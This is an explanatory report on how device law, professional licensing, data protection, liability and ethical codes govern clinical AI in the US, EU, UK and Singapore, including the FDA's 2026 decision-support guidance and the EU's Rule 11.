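# Ethics and Law of Clinical AI: How the Rules Work and Whether They Keep Pace with Its Use in Medicine

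## What clinical AI is and which rules govern it

Clinical AI is software built with machine learning that helps to diagnose or treat patients, predict their health or advise on it. A machine-learning program derives its rules from large numbers of examples, such as past scans with known diagnoses, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell in the United States, authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995. Device law, professional rules, data protection, civil liability and ethical codes each cover part of the field, and most of them are older than the systems they now apply to.

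### The main kinds of clinical AI

Image readers analyse scans, photographs or tissue slides for signs of disease. The FDA's public list of authorised products, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which checks brain scans for signs of a stroke so that a specialist can see urgent cases first.

Risk predictors estimate what will happen to a patient who may be well today. *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (Diagnostic Imaging, November 2026) described new software that uses a three-dimensional mammogram to predict the risk of breast cancer up to five years ahead. An image reader would examine the same mammogram for an existing tumour.

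Note-taking tools, or ambient scribes, record the conversation between doctor and patient and turn it into a draft note for the doctor to check. Chatbots answer questions in ordinary language. A doctor might ask OpenEvidence, a US service for clinicians, which drug suits a patient with kidney disease, and the patient might ask ChatGPT the same question at home. Some chatbots speak. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the company Limbic provides cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, through phone calls with an AI voice. Agents can also take actions. An agent might phone a patient after a hospital stay, record the replies and book an appointment, without anyone directing each step. The company UpDoc uses agents to follow up patients between visits.

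How the law treats clinical AI depends a good deal on how open-ended the output is. An image reader or a risk predictor usually gives one of a known set of answers, such as "stroke suspected" or a risk of 3%. Note-taking tools, chatbots and most agents rely on generative AI, which produces free text or speech, so nobody can list and test every possible answer. Many companies also build such products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another firm trained and may later alter. Some newer products combine the two types. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are each developing software that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report. The FDA has given both projects its breakthrough designation, which speeds up a company's dealings with the agency but does not permit sale.

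### The layers of rules

Suppose a hospital uses an AI program to read a mammogram. The program marks nothing, the radiologist agrees, and a year later it turns out that the scan showed a tumour. Device law determines whether the maker could lawfully sell the program, for what purpose and on what evidence. Professional licensing rules govern the radiologist, who can lose the right to practise for careless work whatever the program showed. Data protection law covers the patient's scan and the thousands of earlier scans on which the maker trained the program. Civil liability law determines whether the patient receives compensation and whether the doctor, the hospital or the maker pays it.

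Ethical codes and accreditation deal with conduct, and often set a higher standard than the law requires. A medical association tells its members how to behave, and an accreditor inspects hospitals against its own criteria. Those criteria have begun to include AI. HIT Consultant (2026) reported that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched an AI certification in June 2026.

Different bodies apply each layer in each place.

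| Layer | What it controls | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device law | The product | FDA | Notified bodies and national authorities | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency |
| Professional licensing | The practitioner | State medical boards | National licensing bodies | General Medical Council, for doctors |
| Data protection | The records | Department of Health and Human Services | National data protection authorities | National data protection regulator |
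| Civil liability | Compensation | Mostly state courts | National courts | Courts of each UK jurisdiction |
| Ethical codes and accreditation | Conduct | American Medical Association, Joint Commission | National medical associations and accreditors | General Medical Council guidance; Care Quality Commission inspections in England |

The FDA reviews devices itself, but it can regulate software only if that software meets the legal definition of a device (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The European Union gives much of the checking to notified bodies, which are private organisations that national authorities appoint to examine a product before its maker may sell it. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supervises the device market.

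In addition to its device law, the EU has the AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems from every industry by risk. Most AI medical devices fall into the high-risk category, and their makers will have to meet the Act's strictest requirements. Britain has no equivalent and relies on its existing law on devices, data, human rights and equality, as Anderson (2025) pointed out in *AI in the NHS*.

These layers developed separately and fit together poorly. A licensing body has no power over a software company, and a device regulator has no power over the radiologist who uses the software. Anderson described British health service bodies working through overlapping rules from the MHRA, the data protection regulator and the Care Quality Commission. None of the three oversees a system from its development to its use on patients. The law also treats a program that recommends a treatment as a product,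 even though the program does part of a practitioner's job. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people now propose regulating generative AI more like a health care provider than a device.

### Reliability, universality and consent

Developers usually describe a diagnostic system's performance with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. If 1,000 women attend a screening clinic and 10 of them have breast cancer, software that flags 9 of those 10 has a sensitivity of 90%. If it clears 891 of the other 990, its specificity is also 90%. The remaining 99 healthy women get a false alarm, so only 9 of the 108 women flagged, or one in twelve, have cancer. A developer can usually raise one number only by lowering the other, because a program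 that flags fainter signs will catch more cancers but also flag more healthy women.

Accuracy, in its strict sense, is the share of all results that are right, which here is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. It can be badly misleading, because a program that flagged nobody would be right about 990 of the women and so be 99% accurate, yet it would miss every cancer.

Reliability is broader than accuracy. A reliable system gives correct enough results consistently, under the conditions in which people actually use it. A program can score well on clean test images but do poorly on blurred ones, or give different answers to the same question on different days. Even a reliable program may not improve patients' health, and researchers have seldom checked whether it does. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found evaluations of outcomes such as death,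 illness or readmission to hospital for only three of the cleared devices.

Universality means that a system works as well in other hospitals, countries and patient groups as it did where its developers built it. People often confuse it with fairness, which concerns whether a system, and the use people make of it, treats groups justly. A system can lack both, as in Anderson's example of skin-cancer tools that may work less well for patients from ethnic minorities because lighter skin dominates the training images. But an image reader that fails on an older make of scanner fails for every patient at that hospital alike, so it lacks universality without favouring any group there. A risk predictor might work equally well for everyone and still serve an unfair purpose, if a hospital used it to turn away patients who would cost too much.

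Informed consent is permission that a patient gives voluntarily after someone has explained what matters to the decision. Notice means only telling the patient that AI is in use. A clinic that puts up a poster about its note-taking tool has given notice, but it does not have consent until a patient who could have refused has agreed.

Surveys of public opinion tend to measure whether people want to be told when AI is used in their care, not whether they want the power to refuse it. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reported for the Pew Research Center that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about such use. Many patients do not currently have even this notice. Mukherjee (2026), in *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*, reported from the same survey that nearly half of adults do not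 know whether AI has played a part in their care. Patients who do not know whether AI was used cannot have given informed consent to its use.

### The scale of use

The FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by September 2026. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the total that month at 1,614, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, and radiology accounts for 1,230 of the total, about three quarters. The real figure is probably higher, because the FDA compiles its list mainly by searching for AI-related terms in published summaries and warns that the list is not comprehensive.

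None of the authorised devices uses generative AI, but generative tools account for much of the recent growth in doctors' use of AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question, 72% used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Hughes (2026), in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*, reported a similar level from a survey by Doximity, which sells its own AI products. In that survey, more than 65% of physicians used AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work.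 Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported that use had surged further by November and that many physicians were turning to AI for clinical decisions despite doubts about its accuracy.

These surveys all rely on physicians' own reports. Usage records are firmer evidence, and they show an even steeper rise. *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Medical School, summarises research on 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. The service had 355 monthly active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, contrasted this with electronic health records, which spread slowly and only after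 government regulation. The FDA has authorised no generative device, so hundreds of thousands of clinicians now consult a product every month that has not passed device review. Whether it should have been reviewed depends on which software counts as a device.

Hospitals adopted risk predictors earlier. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most often to predict the course of an inpatient's illness. Healthcare Dive reported from the same data that 86% of hospitals in larger health systems used it, but only 37% of independent hospitals did. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had built generative AI into their electronic records, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review.

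Note-taking has since become the most widely adopted use. In one survey, 68% of health systems had adopted it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. Figures like this count any use, however small. Deloitte research cited by HIT Consultant found that about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas and only 2% ran it throughout the organisation. Britain started from a lower base, and in April 2025 Anderson still described adoption in its National Health Service as limited.

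There is much less evidence on patients. Experts at a 2025 FDA advisory meeting discussed people who turn to chatbots for mental health support, and MedTech Dive cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use large language models (the technology behind chatbots) reported doing so. That figure is a share of existing users, not of the whole population, and it excludes questions about physical illness. The FDA does not review general-purpose chatbots.

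### Rules for products that stay the same

Lawmakers wrote device law for products that stay the same after approval, such as artificial hips. The Congressional Research Service explained that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to change little during use, and that a maker who wants to change it must generally apply again. Anderson criticized the British rules for also assuming that software is static and requiring a new approval for any substantial change.

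Makers of clinical AI expect to keep revising their products as new data arrive or suppliers replace the underlying foundation models. A system's performance can also shift without any change to the software if the patients or scanners change. Regulators have begun to allow planned updates, but new rules can take years to write, and a new model may be ready in months. The question is whether rules based on a single review before sale can keep clinical AI reliable, make it work for every hospital and patient group, and protect patients' consent as the product changes.

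## Ethical codes and how they become binding duties

Ethical codes cover matters that device law mostly does not, such as how a doctor should use a program and what a hospital should ask before buying one. The World Health Organization (WHO), doctors' associations and groups of researchers have all written codes for clinical AI. None of these bodies can fine a software company or take away a doctor's licence. A principle becomes a binding duty only when a body with that kind of power adopts it, and the duty is often narrower than the principle.

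### What the main codes ask for

Medical ethics usually starts from four principles, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. A clinician should respect the patient's autonomy, do good (beneficence), avoid doing harm (non-maleficence) and treat people justly. These principles work well enough for a doctor deciding what to do for a patient, but they give less guidance when a software company changes a model without anyone at the hospital knowing.

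The WHO's six principles of 2021 keep the older ideas under the headings of human autonomy, safety and well-being, and equity. The WHO added transparency and explainability, accountability, and a requirement that AI be responsive and sustainable, meaning that people should keep assessing it in actual use and limit its environmental impact. In 2024 it issued more than forty recommendations on large multimodal models, generative models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound practitioners, reports that the WHO also warned that these models can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should prevail.

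FUTURE-AI, a guideline published in the BMJ in 2025, is more practical. A consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on six principles and attached 30 practices to them, from design to monitoring. *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes*, a review of AI for drug safety, used some of these practices as a checklist, and most of the examples below come from that review.

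| FUTURE-AI principle | Example of what developers should do |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Identify possible sources of bias at the design stage, such as age, ethnicity or mistakes by the people who labelled the data |
| Universality | State the clinical settings in which the tool will work, and test it on outside data that differ from the training data |
| Traceability | Write technical and clinical documentation |
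| Usability | Establish what health professionals need the tool to do |
| Robustness | Identify how data vary between sources |
| Explainability | Establish what explanation users need, and check that they get it |

Doctors' associations have concentrated on keeping the doctor in charge. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025), a federation of national associations, based its *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* on the "physician in the loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care. The WMA also accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently under human accountability, which is hard to reconcile with a review of every output. It says that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, yet that legal liability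 should fall on developers, hospitals and doctors in proportion to their roles.

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that the software assists people. Its main policy covers oversight, disclosure, generative AI, physicians' liability, privacy and insurers' use of AI, according to the AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine*. Delegates added to the policy in June 2026. Henry (2026) reported in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that they recommended training doctors before they use AI in medical records. They also voted to seek laws requiring AI that acts with some autonomy to work only at the direction of the treating physician. Both associations represent the profession whose authority these policies protect, so their confidence in doctors' supervision is not independent evidence that it works.

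### Four routes from principle to duty

A legislature can write a principle into a statute, and a licensing body can write it into the code it uses to judge practitioners. An accreditor can add it to the standards it uses to inspect hospitals. A hospital can include it in the contract when it buys a product.

Traceability, which means keeping enough of a record to work out afterwards what a system did, has followed all four routes. In the earlier example of the missed tumour, an investigator would want to know which version of the program read the mammogram, what it reported and what the radiologist did next. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, pointed out that such data must be recorded while the system runs, because nobody can reconstruct an explanation later without them. Traceability differs from explainability, since a hospital could hold a complete record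 of an opaque program's outputs and still not know why the program produced them. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for heart specialists, notes that FUTURE-AI separates the two and places the reporting of where data came from and the continuous auditing of algorithms under traceability.

| Route | Who can enforce traceability | Against whom | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
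| Statute, such as the EU AI Act | National authorities | Makers and hospitals | Fines; for makers, removal of the product from sale |
| Licensing code | Licensing body, such as a US state medical board | Individual practitioners | Restriction or loss of the licence |
| Accreditation | Accreditor, such as the Joint Commission | Hospitals | Loss of a certificate or of accreditation |
| Purchasing contract | The buyer, in court if necessary | The supplier | Damages, agreed penalties or an end to the contract |

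The EU AI Act sets out detailed record-keeping duties. Makers of high-risk systems will have to design them to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Makers and hospitals will have to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Six months is short for medicine. If a missed tumour came to light after a year, a hospital that had kept its logs for only the minimum period would no longer have them to show an investigator. In the United States, the AMA is still asking for a much narrower law. According to Henry, it wants any insurer that uses AI to refuse payment for care to have to give the doctor and patient the tool's version history and the clinical logic and evidence behind the refusal.

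Licensing bodies already expect doctors to keep clear and accurate records of care, which would include a note that an AI program flagged nothing. The World Medical Association (WMA) also calls for ways to track AI recommendations against doctors' final decisions. The WMA doesn't license doctors, so they have to follow this advice only where a national body adopts it. Licensing bodies have no authority over the software company, which alone knows exactly what changed between versions of its program. Article 4 of the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, requires health professionals to meet professional standards. The Council of Europe found it unclear whether those standards also bind developers, or whether a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care is a "person" performing a "medical act".

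**Accreditation.** In June 2025, the Joint Commission announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, to bring guidance on AI to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). In September they published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, the reporting of safety events, bias and staff training. The voluntary certification that followed in June 2026 is open to any healthcare organisation but does not certify individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*).

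The traceability expected here is modest. Ken Grubbs, who runs the Joint Commission's certification operations, told Healthcare Dive that a hospital should have some type of registry of the AI products it uses and track changes to it. A good registry could show which version was running on the day of the mammogram, but not what the program reported about that patient. A hospital that loses the certificate can carry on as before. Accreditation itself matters far more, because US hospitals can use it to qualify for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The National Law Review expects the 2025 guidance to inform later accreditation standards. If it does, poor AI records could put a hospital's income at risk.

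A purchasing contract binds the software company directly. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask, before buying, how the vendor tested the tool and whether the vendor will validate or adjust it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The hospital and vendor should also agree on who will monitor the tool, and the vendor should have a channel for reporting changes to the model. CHAI's later playbooks, practical manuals for hospitals, include managing outside suppliers as one of eight elements of responsible use, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

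The 2025 guidance also suggests that hospitals reserve a right to audit vendors and impose penalties, but only for breaches of the agreement on patient data. A hospital that wants logs of the program's outputs has to negotiate for them separately. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a rural clinic buying one ultrasound machine probably cannot. A patient usually cannot enforce a contract between the hospital and the vendor. Many public health systems can also influence developers through health technology assessments, which are formal studies of a product's value that they commission before paying for it. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, proposes using FUTURE-AI to extend these assessments. Developers would then have to consider FUTURE-AI's principles before any contract existed.

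### Gaps between the codes in Singapore

A country's AI guidelines and professional codes may hardly refer to each other. In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Journal of Clinical Medicine, 2026), Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues looked for such gaps across nine documents from Singapore's government bodies and professional councils. Four regulate or guide the use of AI and medical software, and the other five are codes of conduct for doctors, dentists, pharmacists, nurses and midwives, and allied health professionals.

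The researchers compared each document with a list of nine ethical risks that Savulescu and colleagues published in 2024, from unreliable evaluation to the loss of clinicians' skills. They noted whether the document addressed each risk fully, partly or not at all. They then looked for concerns that some documents covered and others omitted or treated differently. Finally, they compared Singapore's rules with those of seven other jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU and China.

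They judged Singapore's rules to be broadly in line with those abroad but poorly connected with one another. None of the five professional codes explicitly mentions the ethical use of AI, although a disciplinary body would apply those codes. The Ministry of Health's AI guidelines call for "patient-centric" design without specifying who speaks for patients or how. Singapore also had no public list of approved AI devices. Data protection duties did not apply to medical records sent to an outside company once someone had removed the patients' names, even though AI can sometimes identify the patients.

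The study ends with 14 recommendations. Regulators should specify which patients developers must consult, at what stage, and whether those patients can trigger a review or only give advice. They should publish a list of approved AI devices, require technical safeguards for shared data even when it contains no names, and clarify who is liable when a system fails. They should also state when, if ever, a professional may use a tool they know is biased. On traceability, Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues also warn that doctors may come to rely on the software too much if they must document their reasons whenever they overrule it, because agreeing with it is less work.

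The most debatable recommendation is that regulators should accept a tool that nobody can explain if professionals can justify relying on it, for instance because it leads to good outcomes and fits the patient's values. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. But the list of risks the researchers used as their standard already favours justification over explanation, so the recommendation partly results from their choice of list. They concede that explanations also help with auditing, finding errors and settling legal responsibility.

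Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe their recommendations as prompts for thought, and they offer other countries their method more than their results. They do not distinguish between types of tool, and they leave out guidance on generative AI. On 10 March, Singapore announced revised health guidelines that cover generative AI, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore revises healthcare AI guidelines*. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues' study appeared on 7 May, so some of its findings were probably already out of date.

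### Can general principles decide cases?

Critics of ethical codes argue that the principles are too general to settle real disputes and conflict with one another. Suppose a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease raises detection from 70% to 90% in one ethnic group and from 70% to 80% in another. Both groups are better off, but there is now a gap of ten percentage points between them. Beneficence favours using the program, but justice counts against it. Neither the four principles nor the WHO's six settle which should prevail.

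Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues acknowledge such conflicts and recommend proportionality, which means carefully weighing the risks and benefits of each option. This leaves open how much a ten-point gap should count. They also quote a rule from Muyskens and colleagues, who studied the same kind of screening in Singapore, that is more useful because it leads to an answer. A hospital may use a tool with some remaining bias if the tool reduces the influence of existing biases, or if its benefit is large enough and every group shares in it, even unevenly. Under that rule the hospital could probably use the eye program, though someone who believes that new inequalities are never acceptable would reject the rule.

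Conflicts can also arise within a single code. The WMA wants AI recommendations tracked against doctors' decisions, but it also wants to prevent hospitals from using data about clinicians to penalise them. A log of every time a doctor overruled the software would help a manager who wanted to penalise doctors. The WMA also says that patients should be able to request the removal of their data from AI systems where this is feasible and lawful, but granting the request could destroy evidence that an auditor needs.

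The objection is therefore sound against bare principles but much weaker against codes that spell out what to do. Detailed rules, however, may not suit every hospital. The Joint Commission first considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI governance body. Its digital chief, William Walders, told Healthcare Dive that it dropped the idea because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also be the person who fixes the boiler. The certification leaves such choices to each organisation. When hospitals asked whether the AI in their laundry's washing machines needed review, Walders said that he would say no, but that the decision was theirs.

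### Do voluntary codes delay law?

A voluntary code may persuade legislators that an industry is already dealing with a problem. In their guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to report AI safety events voluntarily and confidentially to an independent organisation, partly because, they say, this will reduce the potential for "stifling regulatory burden". This is good evidence that they hope to avoid burdensome regulation, but it does not show that any legislature has held back as a result. Confidentiality may make hospitals more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents patients from finding out which hospital made them. For products that the FDA regulates as devices, the guidance also refers hospitals to the agency's own reporting channels.

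Defenders of voluntary codes reply that organizations can revise them in months, while a statute takes years. But nobody can make an organization revise its code, and the record on speed is mixed. The Joint Commission and CHAI published guidance three months after announcing their partnership, and the certification was ready within a year. The WMA, however, adopted a statement on AI in October 2019 and did not replace it until October 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT.

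Codes also often supply the wording of later rules. For example, in 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which called for human oversight, technical robustness and traceability, among other things. Five years later, the AI Act made human oversight, robustness and record-keeping legal requirements for high-risk systems, and its preamble cites the guidelines. The AMA is using its own policies to press for legislation on insurers' AI and on autonomous systems.

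Voluntary codes can lead to law or delay it, and the evidence does not establish which effect is stronger. While the codes remain voluntary, their weakness is that the hospitals whose patients most need protection may not adopt them. A hospital with no AI policy, for example, does not have to apply for the Joint Commission's certificate.

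## Which software counts as a medical device

Device law, unlike a voluntary code, is binding, but only on companies whose products are medical devices. Companies can sell software that falls outside the definition without any device regulator examining it. The United States, the EU and Britain all define a device by its intended use, so a company's advertising can matter as much as the software itself.

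### The four criteria in US law

US law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Read literally, this definition covers a lot of hospital software. Congress narrowed it in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. According to FDA slides on the Act, the definition now excludes software for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying data. The exclusion that matters most for AI is for some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient.

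Decision support software is a medical device unless it meets all four criteria. The examples below come from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on how it interprets the criteria.

| The software must | Example that meets the criterion | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Uses a radiologist's written findings | Measures a nodule on the scan itself |
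| Work from medical information | Uses a single blood glucose result from a laboratory | Uses genetic data with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
| Support a health professional's decision | Ranks the treatment options for arthritis | Gives one definite diagnosis, or advises a patient |
| Let the professional check the basis of its advice | Lists cancer drugs along with the studies behind the ranking | Sounds an alarm for sepsis, when there is no time to check |

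Software that analyses medical images cannot be excluded from the definition of a device, and this keeps most authorised AI devices under review because most are for radiology. The rule also covers an ordinary photograph if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. It applies to "patterns" too, meaning repeated measurements such as the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. The FDA accepts that single and continuous measurements lie on a continuum, but its examples don't cover the cases in between. Software that uses a lung patient's average daily steps can stay outside the definition, while software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings cannot.

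Medical information is roughly what clinicians would discuss with each other or with a patient when making a decision. Less familiar data can also qualify if accepted sources, such as published studies or clinical guidelines, support its relevance. This especially restricts machine learning, because a model may predict illness from an unusual item in the record, such as how often a patient rebooks appointments, before anyone has published a study on the link.

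To count as support, a recommendation must inform a professional's judgement without replacing it. A list of options does this, even if it is ranked by priority, but under the FDA's reading a single specific diagnosis or treatment does not.

The requirement that a professional can check the advice is the hardest for machine learning to meet. Congress wanted doctors to rely mainly on their own judgement, so the FDA recommends that makers disclose the inputs, how they developed and tested the algorithm, and any information missing for the patient. In one FDA example, a company trains software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software is still a device because the doctor cannot tell what it took from the record, whether the company tested it on separate data, or which variables mattered most.

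At the FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an agency official said that a language model may meet the criterion if it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations. But a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The official also said that the agency has no specific recommendations on which usability tests would show that doctors can check a tool's advice. Companies usually make the first judgement about whether their product is a device, though they can ask the FDA for a ruling.

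### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter. Critics, including the chairman of the US Senate's health committee, argued that some of its conditions had no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In January 2025 the FDA rejected a petition against the guidance and defended its positions. A year later it loosened some of them, as the National Law Review pointed out. It issued the new decision-support guidance on 6 January 2026, together with a new wellness guidance, without seeking public comment on either.

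The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy is called enforcement discretion. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic, estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease or chooses between conservative care and a surgeon for chronic back pain. Another example, which comes close to a general diagnostic assistant, is software that presents one diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

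All of these products are still legally devices. Congress did not change the statute, and the guidance does not bind the FDA, so future FDA leaders could withdraw the policy without new legislation. A company that relies on enforcement discretion is less secure than one whose product meets all four criteria.

The FDA still limits the exemption for urgent uses and image analysis. The heart-risk tool loses its exemption if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and the back-pain tool loses its exemption if the pain follows an accident. A tool that plans treatment for cognitive impairment loses its exemption if it also analyses brain scans. Urgency used to count against a product under two of the criteria, but it now counts only when the FDA considers whether the doctor has time to check the advice. The FDA said at its briefing that some 24-hour predictions may still qualify for the exemption.

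The policy's weak point is the phrase "only one option is clinically appropriate". The company decides whether this is true, without submitting anything for the FDA to check before sale. A doctor who sees one diagnosis may also be less likely to think of a second. The FDA describes this danger in its discussion of automation bias, which includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA restricts urgent tools partly for this reason, but a busy doctor in a routine clinic may also have little time to check.

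The Cures Act already excludes lifestyle software unrelated to disease from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) goes further, stating that the agency does not intend to examine whether low-risk products for healthy living are devices. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that this policy now expressly includes wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose and similar measures.

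The wearable must not pierce the skin, substitute for an authorised device or prompt any specific medical action. If it shows numbers that resemble clinical ones, the maker must have validated them. A wristband that reports blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse can qualify, but it becomes a medical device if the maker advertises it as "medical grade". The wearable may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, as long as it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

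The FDA judges risk here mostly by physical danger, such as needles, implants, lasers and radiation. It pays less attention to the harm from an inaccurate reading. Someone with dangerously high blood pressure might see a reassuring figure and put off going to a doctor. The validation requirement offers some protection, but a maker can rely on its own tests, which nobody has to review before sale. The FDA warns that a product's inclusion in the policy does not establish that the product is safe or effective.

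### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU has no equivalent of the Cures Act's exclusion for decision support. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment. General-purpose and lifestyle software is not a device. In a case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. In the US, the FDA lists software that checks for drug interactions among its examples of products that can be exempt from device law.

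The Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

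Makers of most class I devices declare their own compliance with the law, but a notified body must check the compliance of devices in class IIa and above. Rule 11 leaves little clinical AI in class I, since nearly all of it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class does not depend on whether the doctor can check the software's reasoning.

The class also determines how the AI Act treats a product. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. An AI product in class IIa is therefore high-risk, while one in class I is not high-risk by this route. This saves regulators from classifying the product twice, but a maker who wrongly puts its software in class I avoids both assessment by a notified body and the AI Act's strictest duties. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision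 of the Regulation that would move some software into lower classes. If legislators adopt it, some products could become exempt from both.

### Self-declared software and note-taking tools in the United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which take their classification rules from an older EU directive. (Northern Ireland follows the EU's current Regulation.) Diagnostic software is in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and most other medical software is in Class I. A Class IIa product needs a certificate from an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. For a Class I product, the maker declares that it complies with the regulations and registers with the MHRA.

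In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that advised the MHRA, criticised this arrangement because makers self-declare many AI products as Class I, which leaves regulators and hospitals with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Commission thought some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before anyone uses them. It also recommended a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that takes better account of clinical risk. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, as the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reported. Companies can still self-declare, because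 accepting the recommendations does not in itself change the 2002 regulations.

For note-taking tools, much depends on how the maker describes the product. The maker of TORTUS, a tool that uses a large language model, had declared it a Class I device when it took part in a regulatory trial, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which the regulator published in July 2026, gives nine examples. A tool is not a device if it only transcribes a consultation, summarises it, drafts a letter or suggests billing and record codes for conditions mentioned aloud. A clinician must be able to review the result.

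A tool becomes a device if it also offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses, even if an on-screen warning tells doctors not to use them in place of ordinary diagnosis. An agent that decides which tests a patient needs and orders them is also a device. Advertising alone can change a tool's status. In one MHRA example, a summarising tool that is not a device becomes one when the company claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even though the software is the same.

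The FDA takes a similar position on simple summaries and includes discharge papers among its examples of unregulated decision support. EU law has no special rule for note-taking tools, so their status there also depends on whether the maker intends them for a medical purpose.

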